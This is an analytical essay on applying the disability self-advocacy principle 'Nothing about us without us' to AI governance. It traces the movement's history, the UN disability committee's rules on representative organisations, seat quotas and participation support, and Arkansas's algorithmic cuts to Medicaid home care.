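# "Nothing About Us Without Us" in AI Governance: Can the Self-Advocacy Model Give Affected People a Direct Voice?

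## What self-advocacy is and who makes the rules for AI

Self-advocacy is the practice of people with disabilities speaking publicly on their own behalf, together with others like them, and the political movement that grew from that practice. Most self-advocates have an intellectual or developmental disability, a lifelong condition that affects learning, communication or everyday living. One woman interviewed for *A conceptual framework for self-advocacy by people with intellectual disabilities* said, "No one can make decisions for me; I can make my own decisions."

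The self-advocacy movement took shape between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, when parents and professionals did most of the speaking for disabled people. Its demand for a direct voice has since led to rules about who counts as a representative, how many seats representatives hold and what help they get. AI raises a similar problem. Committees and agencies write and enforce the rules for systems that sort job applications, calculate benefits and answer people's questions, but most of the people affected have no part in that work. Whether the disability movement's rules could work for AI too depends partly on what they were originally meant to do.

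### From "We Speak for Them" to People First

Parents organised first. In the United States their national body was the National Association for Retarded Children ("retarded" was the standard word then, and self-advocates later fought to get rid of it). One of its early leaflets was titled *We Speak for Them*. Gunnar Dybwad, a professor who supported parents' groups and later self-advocates, recalled the leaflet in a 1987 interview included in *The Self-Advocacy Movement*, by the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities. He thought the parents sincerely believed that nobody else was ready to speak for their children. The difficulty came when the children grew up and voiced opinions their parents had not expected.

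The first clubs formed in Sweden. Bengt Nirje, who directed a Swedish association for people with intellectual disabilities, brought members together with college students, who had to let the members make their own decisions, including bad ones. In *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* (1993), from the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities, he dated the first club to 1965 and the first national meeting, of twenty people, to 1968. The participants discussed leisure, job training, holidays, and wages in sheltered workshops, which employ disabled people apart from other workers. The next spring, 16 adults took a weekend course in how to form a club, debate, reach a decision and chair a meeting. The Swedish parents' association arranged both events, so parents, whom self-advocates would later push aside, helped them get started. After a larger meeting in 1970, Nirje recalled, opponents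 insisted that the participants could not think and that the whole effort was dangerous.

The idea then spread through conferences. *Self-Advocacy History Before 1984* (Williams, 2021) traces it from Sweden to a 1972 event in England, where Williams led discussions, and then to British Columbia in 1973 and Oregon in 1974. According to a timeline from the Alaska Department of Health, the Campaign for the Mentally Handicapped organised the English event and the Spastics Society, a charity, sponsored it. *Celebrating Self Advocacy Leaders* (Garnett and Walmsley, 2021) quotes one participant, who had lived in a long-stay hospital, as saying that residents could say things, "but not without being told to shut up."

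In British Columbia, advisers without disabilities seemed to do much of the talking. Visitors from Oregon went home and planned a conference of their own. At a planning meeting, a man who disliked the label "mentally retarded" said he wanted people to know him as a person first, and the new organisation took the name People First. The planners expected a few hundred people at the conference. The Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities says nearly 600 came, while *People First*, by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, puts the figure at over 500. *Changing the Debate* (2016), an article in the *Oregon Historical Quarterly*, finds, though, that American self-advocacy grew in part out of the parents' movement.

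Britain already had a limited form of representation. Williams cites a 1980 survey which found that 123 adult training centres, about a third of those in England and Wales, had or had once had a council of the people who attended them. These councils operated within the services, and Shapland, in *Speaking up for 50 years*, describes such groups as hamstrung because staff, parents and carers still made the decisions. Gary Bourlet, who belonged to one such group, a six-member forum under the charity Mencap, told Garnett and Walmsley, "We didn't have enough power."

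In 1984 Bourlet travelled with an English delegation to Tacoma, in Washington State, for the first international self-advocacy conference. When he returned, he and others founded People First London and Thames, which worked to start groups that no service controlled. The delegates at Tacoma had voted to hold the next conference in Britain, and it took place in 1988. By then self-advocates wanted organisations that belonged to their members, as well as a chance to be heard.

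### One authority for everything

That insistence on independence makes more sense given that many early self-advocates had lived in what the sociologist Goffman, in *Asylums* (1961), called total institutions. Most people sleep, work and play in different places under different authorities, but residents of a total institution do all three in one place under one authority. They do so alongside a large group of people whom the staff treat alike, on a timetable set from above. The same people therefore decided where a resident slept, what he ate and when, how he spent the afternoon, and whom he saw.

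Goffman drew mainly on mental hospitals and prisons, but the features he identified recur in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *Guidelines on deinstitutionalization, including in emergencies* (2022). The guidelines list the marks of an institution for disabled people, including a lack of control over day-to-day decisions, no choice of housemates, a rigid routine, and little or no influence over who provides assistance.

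This condition is political as well as uncomfortable. Someone who quarrels with an employer still has a home, friends and perhaps another employer to go to. A resident who complained about supper had to complain to the people who also controlled his bed, his outings and his chances of leaving. He had nobody else to appeal to, and it was often safer to stay silent. Patrick Burke of People First Merseyside, who entered long-term care at the age of five, told Garnett and Walmsley that he was about 40 "the first time ever that I spoke to anybody".

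Closing the institutions was therefore one of the movement's first aims, and Steele et al. trace the movement's origin to the campaigns to close them. A committee of self-advocates from seven countries later wrote principles for the international federation now called Inclusion International. The principles, which appear in *The Goals of Self-Advocacy*, by the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities, call on self-advocates to close every institution.

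In the United States, the number of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in institutions fell from a peak of 194,650 to 15,281 in 2021, according to the State of the States in Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (2024), a project that tracks public spending on services. It is hard to say how much of that fall self-advocates brought about, because federal money for care at home, available from 1981, also helped reduce the number.

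### Where the slogan comes from

Popular accounts trace "Nothing about us without us" to a law the Polish parliament adopted at Radom in 1505. The law is named *Nihil novi* ("nothing new") for its central promise that the king would decide nothing new without common consent. According to the website Polish History, it stopped the king and the Senate from issuing laws unless the senators and the gentry's elected deputies agreed. Constitutional historians date Poland's "nobles' democracy" from it. The law gave the nobility a voice but changed nothing for most of the population, because the king could still make decisions about royal towns, mines, peasants and Jews on his own.

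The Polish phrase *nic o nas bez nas*, "nothing about us without us", paraphrases the law rather than quoting it. It was in use in Poland by the early 1970s, when the film-maker Krzysztof Kieślowski used it in the title of a documentary about workers.

How the phrase reached disability activists is much less certain. The best evidence is in *Nothing About Us Without Us* (Charlton, 1998), the book that made the slogan widely known. Charlton, an American activist, first heard it in South Africa in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who used it separately. Both had heard it from someone from Eastern Europe at an international disability rights conference, but Charlton names neither the speaker nor the conference.

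In his own later account, *Nothing About Us Without Us*, Rowland (2004) recalls his organisation adopting the slogan during the struggle against apartheid. He writes that three people became disabled for every person who died in that struggle. His opening chapter uses the slogan as its title but does not mention any East European.

Later retellings have smoothed this over, or contradicted it:

- CCRW's *Understanding Nothing About Us Without Us*, from a Canadian employment organisation, moves the conference itself to Eastern Europe, where Charlton had placed only the speaker's origin.
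- The Washington State Developmental Disabilities Council's *1960's The Roots of the People First Movement* has self-advocates in several countries sharing the slogan by the early 1970s, and cites nothing for it.
- ESCWA's *The Global Movement of Organizations of Persons with Disabilities*, from the United Nations commission for Western Asia, dates the slogan to the negotiations over the UN disability convention of 2006. That cannot be right, since Charlton's book was already in print in 1998.

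There is good evidence that South African activists were using the slogan by 1993 and credited it to an East European. A link to 1505 is plausible because the phrase was well known in Poland, but it depends on one person whom nobody has identified.

### Two movements that overlap

Charlton's book also shows why it is risky to equate the slogan with self-advocacy. He interviewed more than fifty disability activists in ten countries, and he admits that people with mental and cognitive disabilities are notably absent from the book, although he considers them the largest category of disabled people.

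The founding event of the wider disability movement took place in Winnipeg in 1980, at a conference of Rehabilitation International, then the main international organisation in the field. Rehabilitation International let disabled people attend its conferences as observers but did not let them speak. According to People with Disability Australia's *Disabled Peoples International*, disabled participants walked out and decided to form their own organisation, Disabled Peoples' International.

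Both movements oppose professionals who assume they know best, and they use much of the same language. Both care about the difference between an organisation *of* disabled people, which they run themselves, and an organisation *for* them, which others run. The National Federation of the Blind, founded in the United States in 1940, chose "of" for that reason. The movements differ over help. A blind lawyer may need documents in braille, but she does not usually need help working out what she thinks of them. Self-advocacy groups have relied from the start on support people without intellectual disabilities, and the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities considers the groups' success largely dependent on them. These helpers are supposed to support members without controlling them, but the advisers who did the talking in British Columbia show how easily support can become control.

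### Four claims in one slogan

"Nothing about us without us" contains at least four separate demands, and a body can meet one while ignoring the rest.

1. Who speaks: the speaker should be a member of the group, and not a parent, professional or charity acting for it.
2. Who chooses the speaker: the group should pick its own representative, and the body that wants to hear from the group should not.
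3. How many seats: the group should have enough places for its view to count when others disagree.
4. What power and support come with a seat: the representative should be able to affect the decision, and should get the help needed to take part.

The history above includes examples of each claim being denied. The leaflet *We Speak for Them* denied the claim about who speaks. So did the observer rule at Rehabilitation International, under which disabled people could attend but not speak.

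Outsiders cannot easily tell a hand-picked member of the group from an elected one. John Hersov, who advised Bourlet's forum in London, often heard from sceptics that he worked only with "the cream". He answered that he would happily work with whomever they sent. Their suspicion was still fair, because whoever selects the speakers can select agreeable or untypical ones. People First groups dealt with this by electing their officers, though some appointed the first ones until everybody had learned how voting worked.

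The slogan doesn't specify how many of the people affected must take part. One affected person in a room of thirty would satisfy its wording, and disability law has since had to set figures.

Support can be as simple as a lift to a meeting. A group in Massachusetts advertised in the local paper for volunteer drivers and gave them a defined job, so that members would not have to ask for favours. Support can also be money. After a 2001 government policy paper, England set up a National Forum for People with Learning Disabilities, with nine regional forums reporting to it. Shapland records that members found the structure hard to navigate but that it gave them a say in policies affecting their lives, and that the government withdrew its funding in 2017.

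### Who makes the rules for AI

Two kinds of body matter most for who gets a seat in AI governance. One is the standards body, an organisation whose committees write technical or procedural requirements that companies follow and that laws may refer to. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization, which published a standard in 2023, with a sister organisation for electrical technology, on how a company should manage its AI systems. Committee members are mostly experts sent by companies, universities, public agencies and national standards organisations, and they work through drafts until they reach broad agreement.

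Many of the decisions standards committees make are technical, but some are not. A committee writing a standard for software that screens job applicants, for example, has to decide which groups a fairness test must cover, how large a gap between groups counts as a fault, and what the company must record and disclose. If the test leaves out people with speech impairments, a company can pass it with a video-interview tool that gives all of them lower scores.

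Standards are usually formally voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards organisations is drafting many of those standards.

An oversight body is a public or private body that supervises, advises on or enforces rules for AI. It mostly works after the standard-writer has finished, deciding which complaints to pursue, whether a particular company has broken a rule, and what should happen next. These bodies' powers vary enormously. A regulator may be able to demand documents, impose fines or order a product off the market. An advisory panel, such as the Advisory Forum that the AI Act creates, can only recommend, and a company's own ethics board has whatever powers the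 company gives it. As in the fourth claim, the value of a seat therefore depends on the body's powers.

"Affected people" covers everyone whose life an AI system changes, including those who work on it or live beside the data centre that runs it. This report distinguishes two groups among them. An AI user is a person who chooses to operate an AI system, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing letter from her landlord. An AI subject is a person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision, often without that person having chosen it. If the same tenant applies for another flat and the letting agency uses a program to score applicants, she becomes an AI subject, and she may never learn that the program exists.

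The subject's position is closer than the user's to the one that produced self-advocacy. A user who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but the applicant cannot choose a different scoring program, and she may have nobody to complain to except the agency that relied on the score. The likeness has limits, since no letting agency also controls her meals, her work and her visitors. But in her case, as in the hospital resident's, other people decided against her under rules she had no part in writing.

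## How the disability model decides who may speak for whom

In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a treaty that made part of the slogan a legal duty. By September 2024 it had 191 parties, according to the *Report of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2025), by the experts who supervise the treaty. Article 4(3) requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, when making laws and policies that concern them. Article 33(3) gives those organisations a role in monitoring whether governments comply.

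Neither article defines a representative organisation, so a government could claim to comply by consulting the charities and parents' associations that self-advocates had tried to free themselves from. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities closed much of that gap in *General comment No. 7 (2018) on the participation of persons with disabilities*, which set out whom governments should consult, when, and what they owe people afterwards.

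A general comment is a supervising committee's account of what its treaty requires. Unlike the treaty, it does not bind states, and the committee presents No. 7 as a clarification of duties they already have. Courts may still take such a reading seriously. In a 2010 case about another human rights treaty, the International Court of Justice said it should give great weight to the supervising committee's interpretation, though it was not obliged to follow it.

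The committee has few ways to make a reluctant government accept its interpretation. It examines states' reports and makes recommendations, but takes six years on average to reach a state's first report and four to reach a later one. Individuals can bring complaints only against the 106 states that have joined a separate protocol. Most of the rules in No. 7 are therefore strong guidance on how to carry out a binding duty, and they gain force where a national law or court adopts them.

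### Who counts as a representative organisation

In paragraph 11, the UN committee counts a group as an organisation of persons with disabilities only if disabled people lead, direct and govern it and make up "a clear majority" of its members. It should exist mainly to defend disabled people's rights and be independent of public authorities. It may cover one impairment or all of them, and operate anywhere from one town to the whole world.

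The test is whether disabled people control the organisation. A national charity with a large research department fails if most of its trustees and members are not disabled. A People First club with twelve members can pass, even if it pays a non-disabled adviser, as long as the members run the club and the adviser works for them.

Some disabled people thought the definition was too strict. The *Summary record (partial) of the 397th meeting* (2018) reports that when the committee discussed a draft in August 2018, Mr. Kofmel of Autistic Minority International objected that the definition would shut out most autistic people's groups because they organise informally and mostly through social media. The final text partly addresses this objection by recognising self-advocacy networks that are "loosely and/or locally formed" and asking states not to require registration for taking part in broad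 consultations. But an online group with no officers or membership list may still struggle to show who governs it.

Paragraph 12 lists self-advocacy organisations as a separate type. The UN committee calls it fundamentally important that they exist and have support, "sometimes extensive", so that members can express their opinions. Laws in many countries deny people with intellectual disabilities legal capacity, the power to make legally recognised decisions, and officials then refuse to register these people's groups. The committee wants states to repeal these laws and, in the meantime, make funding available to unregistered groups.

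Umbrella organisations, which are coalitions of disabled people's organisations, may speak only for their member organisations, and only on matters that those members have decided together. A government may not use the existence of an umbrella organisation as a reason to turn other groups away. ENIL, a European network of disabled people that campaigns for independent living, concludes that no organisation may call itself representative of all disabled people. It planned to check its own membership against the general comment, and to cite the comment when authorities defend a bad decision by saying they consulted disabled people.

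Paragraph 13 deals with organisations *for* disabled people. The committee objects that they may have a conflict of interest, since they may put their own purposes as private bodies ahead of disabled people's rights. Suppose a ministry asks whether to close group homes, and a charity that runs forty of them replies. Its staff may be sincere and may know the homes better than anyone, but the charity loses income if they close. The committee asks states to give priority to the views of organisations run by disabled people, but it does not ban other organisations from consultations.

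### When a government has to ask

The UN committee applies the duty beyond disability law, to any measure that may directly or indirectly affect disabled people's rights. Its examples include disability pensions and personal assistance, which affect those rights directly, and electoral law and general education and employment policy, which affect them indirectly.

Officials sometimes say that a measure has nothing to do with disability. Paragraph 19 of the committee's general comment then requires the public authority to show that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately, or else consult them. Suppose a labour ministry drafts rules for software that ranks job applicants. The ministry considers the rules neutral, but an association of deaf people disagrees. The ministry must show that the software will not harm the association's members, or else consult them. The association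 does not have to prove harm, which it could hardly do without access to the software. This may be the general comment's most useful rule for AI subjects, who often cannot see the systems used to assess them.

The committee wants consultation to begin early and to be mandatory before a law, regulation or policy is approved. It also asks for realistic deadlines, because many of these organisations depend on volunteers.

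Under paragraph 23, the authority should also tell the organisations what it decided and explain, in a form they can understand, how it considered their views and why it reached its conclusion. This does not give the organisations a veto. A ministry can reject the deaf association's advice and still comply, as long as it gave that advice due weight and explains its reasons. The explanation gives the association something specific to challenge. Where a government has skipped consultation altogether, the committee suggests that courts could suspend the process, send it back to an earlier stage, delay the decision or quash it.

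Under paragraph 53, states should give disabled people's organisations seats on standing committees and task forces, and the right to nominate the people who fill them, but the paragraph doesn't specify how many seats.

### How many seats, and who fills them

National laws do set numbers. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, and its best-known quota comes from a separate federal law on developmental disabilities. Every state and territory has a federally funded council that advocates for people with these disabilities and pays for projects, as the Louisiana Developmental Disabilities Council's *Council Policies & Procedures* (2026) explains. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, at least 60% of each council's members must be people with developmental disabilities or their relatives or guardians. These are reserved seats, meaning that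 only members of the named groups may fill them. The law then divides them into thirds. A council of 30 would look like this:

| Seats | Who may fill them |
|---|---|
| 6 | People with developmental disabilities |
| 6 | Parents or guardians of children with developmental disabilities, and close relatives or guardians of adults who "cannot advocate for themselves" |
| 6 | A combination of the two groups above |
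| 12 | State agencies, university centres, the state's legal protection service, and local or non-profit groups concerned with services |

The 60% figure comes to 18 seats on a 30-member council, but the law reserves only six of them, a fifth of the council, for disabled people alone. A state may appoint more. At least one of the 18 members must have lived in an institution, or be the relative or guardian of someone who has. The law also bars people from these 18 seats if they work for a state agency that receives money or provides services under the programme, or if they help manage any other body that does. This rule addresses the conflict of interest described in paragraph 13.

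The governor, not disabled people, chooses who fills these seats, and must ask for recommendations but need not follow them. In Louisiana, a committee of the existing 28-member council interviews applicants, the council sends its preferred names to the governor, and the state senate must confirm the governor's choices. Nominees must return a notarised questionnaire and resolve any tax problems. A self-advocate can be appointed without any self-advocacy group voting for her. Once appointed, she must keep to the council's approved positions whenever she speaks for it. These rules fall short of the right to nominate in paragraph 53.

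The same law does help self-advocates organise outside the council. *The DD Act Part B* (2021), a copy of the statute with plain-language annotations by staff at Kentucky's developmental disabilities council, sets out what each state's five-year plan must contain. One required goal, for every year of the grant, is to establish or strengthen direct funding for a statewide self-advocacy organisation led by people with developmental disabilities. Another is to support experienced disabled leaders in training new ones. This funding may do as much for a direct voice as the council seats, because it pays for a body that the governor does not appoint.

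Canada's rule sets a more ambitious target for the share of seats but is less binding than the American one. The Government of Canada's *Accessible Canada Act* (2019) covers the federal organisation that develops accessibility standards, which later included one on AI. When the cabinet appoints the organisation's directors, it must have regard to the aim of keeping disabled people in the majority at all times, "as far as possible". On a board of eleven, that would mean six disabled people, not counting relatives. But "as far as possible" lets a government say that it looked and could not find enough people, whereas the American law requires "not less than 60 percent".

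Canada's majority rule also applies only to the board, which sets the organisation's direction and supervises its work. The chief executive may set up committees to help write the standards, and the Act's provision on those committees requires the chief executive only to publish their terms of reference and members' names. The Act also does not reserve a seat for anyone with an intellectual disability. The cabinet is to consider the diversity of Canadians' disabilities, but a board made up mostly of lawyers who are blind or deaf would still meet the majority rule.

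### What it takes to use a seat

Inclusion International says that more than 1,500 people with intellectual disabilities and family members, from almost 100 countries, helped write its guidelines, *Listen Include Respect* (2022). Mark, a self-advocate from Malawi, says in his introduction to them, "Just being in the room is not inclusion." He explains that organisations invite people with intellectual disabilities to meetings but do not always give them the support or time to take part. This support is mostly ordinary, and much of it costs money.

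Easy Read is a format that combines short sentences and simple words with pictures and a clean layout. Disability Equality Scotland's *Easy Read Service Pricing Policy* (2026) lists the rates of one disabled people's organisation that produces it. A text of up to 1,000 words costs £290, and one of 10,000 words costs £2,904. Consultation papers and surveys cost 30% more because of their layout, so a 5,000-word consultation paper costs £1,887.60. For another £150 an hour, a group of people who use Easy Read will check whether the document works.

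Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Converting a short text to Easy Read takes two or three weeks, and anything much over 2,500 words takes five weeks or more. A committee that circulates drafts a week before it meets therefore shuts out Easy Read users, whatever its budget. An Easy Read document should also ideally run to no more than 20 pages, so somebody has to decide what to leave out of a long technical draft, and a member who relies on the Easy Read version may never learn what was cut.

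Many members will also want a support person. *Best practice for inclusive meetings* (2022), from CID, an Australian organisation for people with intellectual disability, describes a supporter who goes through the papers with the member beforehand, explains how a formal meeting works, helps her have her say, and talks the meeting over with her afterwards. *Engaging with people with a learning (intellectual) disability*, from Whaikaha, New Zealand's disability ministry, advises the member and supporter to agree on a plan in advance. It also warns organisers that assistants often talk quietly to the person they are helping during the meeting, which an uninformed chair might mistake for rudeness.

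This kind of help is relatively inexpensive. In California, the State Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Administrative Committee Meeting* (2024) records a recommendation to pay facilitators, who help members take part, $21.67 an hour and personal attendants $20.72. At the facilitator rate, four hours of preparation and a six-hour meeting would cost $216.70. Louisiana's council pays an hourly rate and travel costs, but only if its executive director has approved the support beforehand. In New Zealand, Whaikaha tells organisers to expect to pay for an assistant's travel and accommodation where relevant, and possibly their time.

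Preparation takes the member and the supporter several hours, and it constrains everyone else. CID advises organisers to ask people how long they need with the papers, to test any technology in advance, and to stick to the agenda, because that is what people prepared for. An amendment introduced on the morning of the meeting undoes that preparation. Louisiana's council gives new members an orientation session and a mentor, and it invites nominees to sit in as guests while they wait for the governor to appoint them.

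In the meeting itself, the main adjustment is a slower pace. The chair takes one topic at a time, says when it is over, explains unavoidable technical terms, and allows ten-minute breaks. Meetings therefore run longer or cover less, especially when interpreters are involved. UN conference services limited remote interpretation to 30 minutes in three-hour hybrid meetings, and the UN committee found that this hurt the online participation of people with intellectual disabilities, who needed more time to express their views. Adjustments can also conflict. Kofmel told the committee that arrangements made for other disabled people often overload autistic people's senses.

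Most officials and professionals draw a salary while they serve on a committee, but self-advocates often do not. The U.S. Code lets councils cover child care and personal assistance, and lets them pay a stipend to members who have no job or who lose wages by attending. In Washington, DC, DDS's *Stipends Procedure* (2016) capped stipends at $50 per person per meeting, excluding child care. Canada's standards directors receive a fee set by the cabinet, plus expenses. Accepting any role can be risky for people who live on disability benefits, because officials may treat it as evidence that they can work. A higher stipend would not remove this danger, which Kofmel raised in 2018.

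Easy Read is the most expensive item here, but one document can serve every member who needs it, while each supporter usually helps one person. For a body that already pays for venues, flights and consultants, these sums don't look prohibitive. The committee that wrote the rules holds that the right to participate is not subject to "any form of budgetary restriction". The late Sir Robert Martin of New Zealand, the only person with an intellectual disability to have served on any UN human rights treaty body, pushed for the committee's materials to appear in easy-read formats, according to HPOD, Harvard Law School's disability project. Yet the committee had no Easy Read or plain-language documents at its four sessions in 2023 and 2024, and the UN's budget bodies had not approved the funds to provide them.

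### When the helper steers the answer

The practical help rests on a principle called supported decision-making. Casey (2023) defines this as an arrangement in which the person who needs support chooses someone to help with a decision but makes the final decision themselves. Under the older arrangement, a guardian decided for people based on the guardian's own judgment of their best interests, whereas a supporter is meant to work from what the person wants. On a committee, the supporter explains the options and their probable consequences, waits for the member to decide, and then helps her express her decision. This mostly takes time, which has to come from someone she trusts.

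Members may end up voicing their supporter's opinion instead of their own, even when the supporter acts in good faith. A supporter who explains a 40-page draft in ten minutes has already chosen what matters, and speaking warmly about one option may be enough to decide the member's answer. Some people also say yes because they believe it is the expected answer. Whaikaha therefore advises organisers not to rely on asking "Do you understand?" and to invite the person to explain the point in their own words.

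In Pryke's (2024) master's thesis at McMaster University in Canada, people with intellectual disabilities said that support workers directed them or did things for them, which deprived them of chances to build skills. The study concerned support in general, so it does not show how often this happens on committees, where other members cannot easily tell whether a helper is whispering an explanation or an answer.

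The guidance offers several partial safeguards. CID asks supporters to be impartial, to give only as much help as the member needs, and to aim to reduce it as her confidence grows. *Before the interview* (2024), by IRN, an Irish network in which people with intellectual disabilities carry out research, includes a note for the researcher to hand to a helper. The note reads "Don't speak for me" and asks the helper not to jump in and take over. It was written for research interviews, but a committee member could use one just as well.

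Who employs the supporter probably matters more than any instructions the supporter is given. A supporter paid by a service provider brings the conflict of interest described in paragraph 13 into the meeting. Louisiana requires prior approval for paid help, so the council's own director decides whether a member gets it. New Zealand's arrangement is better in this respect. People First New Zealand, which is governed by people with learning disabilities, trains and supplies meeting assistants, so the assistant can answer to an organisation of disabled people.

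### The place the law keeps for families

The law sometimes allows a mother to speak for her adult son, although the slogan, taken literally, does not. The convention's experts and the US Congress set different limits on this.

The UN committee allows family organisations into consultations only if people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, or disabled children, want their families to support them there. The relatives' job is to help them "to have a voice and take full control of their own lives". Elsewhere in the general comment, the committee describes the role of parents and families as "supportive". On decisions in private life, Inclusion Ireland's *New Guide Helps Families and Supporters Understand Their Role in Supported Decision-Making* similarly recognises a valuable role for relatives when the person wants to include them. The condition is hardest to apply to people who cannot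 easily make their wishes known, and parents and self-advocates disagree about who should speak for them.

American law does not require such consent. It reserves as many council seats for relatives and guardians as it guarantees to disabled people. A parent of a disabled child qualifies even if the child can speak for herself. A relative of a disabled adult qualifies only if the adult "cannot advocate for themselves", but the section on council membership includes no test for this. HDI Learning's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course on how the councils work, adds that a guardian must be appointed by a court. Under the same guidance, a council member whose disabled relative dies may serve out the term but cannot be reappointed, because the seat depended on that relationship.

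The American quota can let relatives outnumber disabled people. A council of 30 has 18 reserved seats, including six mixed seats. If a governor gave five of the mixed seats to family members, eleven relatives or guardians would hold reserved seats, compared with seven people with developmental disabilities.

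## The case for reserving seats for affected people

The disability movement's claim to a direct voice rests on three arguments that people now also make about AI. The first is that affected people know of harms that others miss. The second is that anyone else who speaks for them has interests of their own. The third is that ruling people without giving them a say wrongs them, even when the result is good. These arguments support different kinds of seat.

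### Knowledge, interests and equal standing

The argument from knowledge is that people who live under a system learn things its designers don't. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to the US government's request for ideas on AI policy, gives the example of a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet. A self-driving car that failed to detect her could kill her, and an engineer who had only seen wheelchairs roll forwards would have no reason to test for this. Meg Young, who researches public participation in technology, argues in *Participatory AI?* (2025) that developers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm. She accepts that these people won't represent everybody, but she expects them to prompt specific changes that protect others too. This supports reserving seats only if a committee also learns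 such things better from a member than by asking people outside the committee.

The argument from interests extends the UN committee's worry about charities that run group homes. A spokesperson's aims sometimes differ from those of the people she speaks for, and those people often can't tell when. A company's accessibility team wants the product to launch. A civil rights lawyer needs a claim that a court will accept, which may not be her client's main complaint. But affected people have private interests too, and a benefits recipient on a committee might favour rules that suit her own condition. The argument therefore supports a member whom the group chooses and can remove, rather than just anyone who shares its condition.

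The argument from equal standing doesn't depend on results. Suppose a state replaced its nurses with software that made no mistakes and gave everyone more hours of care. On this view, the state would still have wronged the recipients, because it decided how they live without giving them a say. Opponents can answer that recipients vote for the legislators who oversee the state's agencies. This is a fair answer for a state agency but a weak one for a letting agency or a standards committee, which nobody elects. A harder problem for supporters is that a seat gives a say mainly to the person who sits in it. Thousands of others share in it only if they chose her and can question her. A governor's appointee might bring useful knowledge to a committee without giving other affected people that say.

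### How Arkansas cut home care by formula

A long dispute in Arkansas is a fair test of the argument from knowledge. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for help at home there so that disabled and older people can stay out of nursing homes. Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the tiny town of Cash, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), the state used to pay for 56 hours of care a week, which his parents provided.

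Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care a person needed. The state then lengthened the assessment to more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. In January 2016 the state gave the decision to software. The software sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for recipients, *ARChoices*. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that only about 60 of the answers counted. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month. The program followed rules that people had written, like a flowchart, so it was far easier to inspect than a system that learns from data.

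A review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32. State officials said that many other people's hours went up, and that nurses' decisions had been arbitrary and open to favouritism. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. The state also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours.

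Ledgerwood's family lost hours too. Ledgerwood had fought the agency over his care before, and he contacted Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas. When De Liban asked how the system worked, nurses told him it was the computer. Senior officials later testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody at the agency who could. In 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court for Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman who took part through her son. The recipients learned what the calculation was only after Legal Aid sued.

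The first error came to light in court, where Brant Fries, the professor who designed the method, had come to explain how it worked. Fries heads interRAI, the non-profit research group behind the method. De Liban asked him to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. Fries went through her numbers, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours. The company that ran the software had installed a version that did not account for diabetes, and Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19% of all recipients. He denied that using this version was an error, since New York used it too. The company did accept blame for separately miscoding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

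The courts helped, but on narrower grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the federal judge found that the state had given Jacobs inadequate notice, but rejected her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria a person can find out. The state rewrote its notices and resumed using the algorithm. Seven recipients then sued in state court, alleging that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%. That court issued a temporary order protecting the seven, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services itself says he found that its original public notice hadn't mentioned the nature and significance of the change.

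The state now had to hold the hearings it had skipped, and disabled recipients testified. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a legislative panel approved the rule, though the panel's chairman told the recipients that the formula "is not the system we want". One reason to approve it anyway was that 1,869 new enrollees had received no hours at all during the freeze. The head of an agency for older people agreed that the cuts were wrong but pointed out that 30 hours would still be a big help to somebody who has none.

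The judge lifted his ban in October 2018, and a different method replaced the formula in January 2019. But the new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, from De Liban's later organisation, TechTonic Justice. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit over improper cuts and terminations, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). In May 2026 the National Health Law Program listed a similar new lawsuit against Nebraska over an algorithm that cuts home care.

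### Would a recipient on the design body have caught it?

Any answer is partly a guess, but it differs from fault to fault.

| What went wrong | How it came to light | Would a recipient have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many people with high needs lost a large share of their hours | Recipients received their new care plans | Probably, if the state had first tried the formula on real cases |
| An assessor recorded "no foot problems" for an amputee | De Liban collected absurd results | Probably, since recipients knew the questions from their own assessments |
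| The software left out diabetes | The designer recalculated one person's case | Probably not, without a similar check |
| The software miscoded cerebral palsy | It emerged during the lawsuit | Perhaps, if a member with cerebral palsy had asked for a check of her own result |

The recipient's influence would also have depended on which body they joined. InterRAI designed the method, the state set the hours for each group, and a software company wrote the code. A recipient on the state's committee could have objected to the hours without ever seeing the code. A recipient at interRAI would have had no say over the hours, which affected people's lives most.

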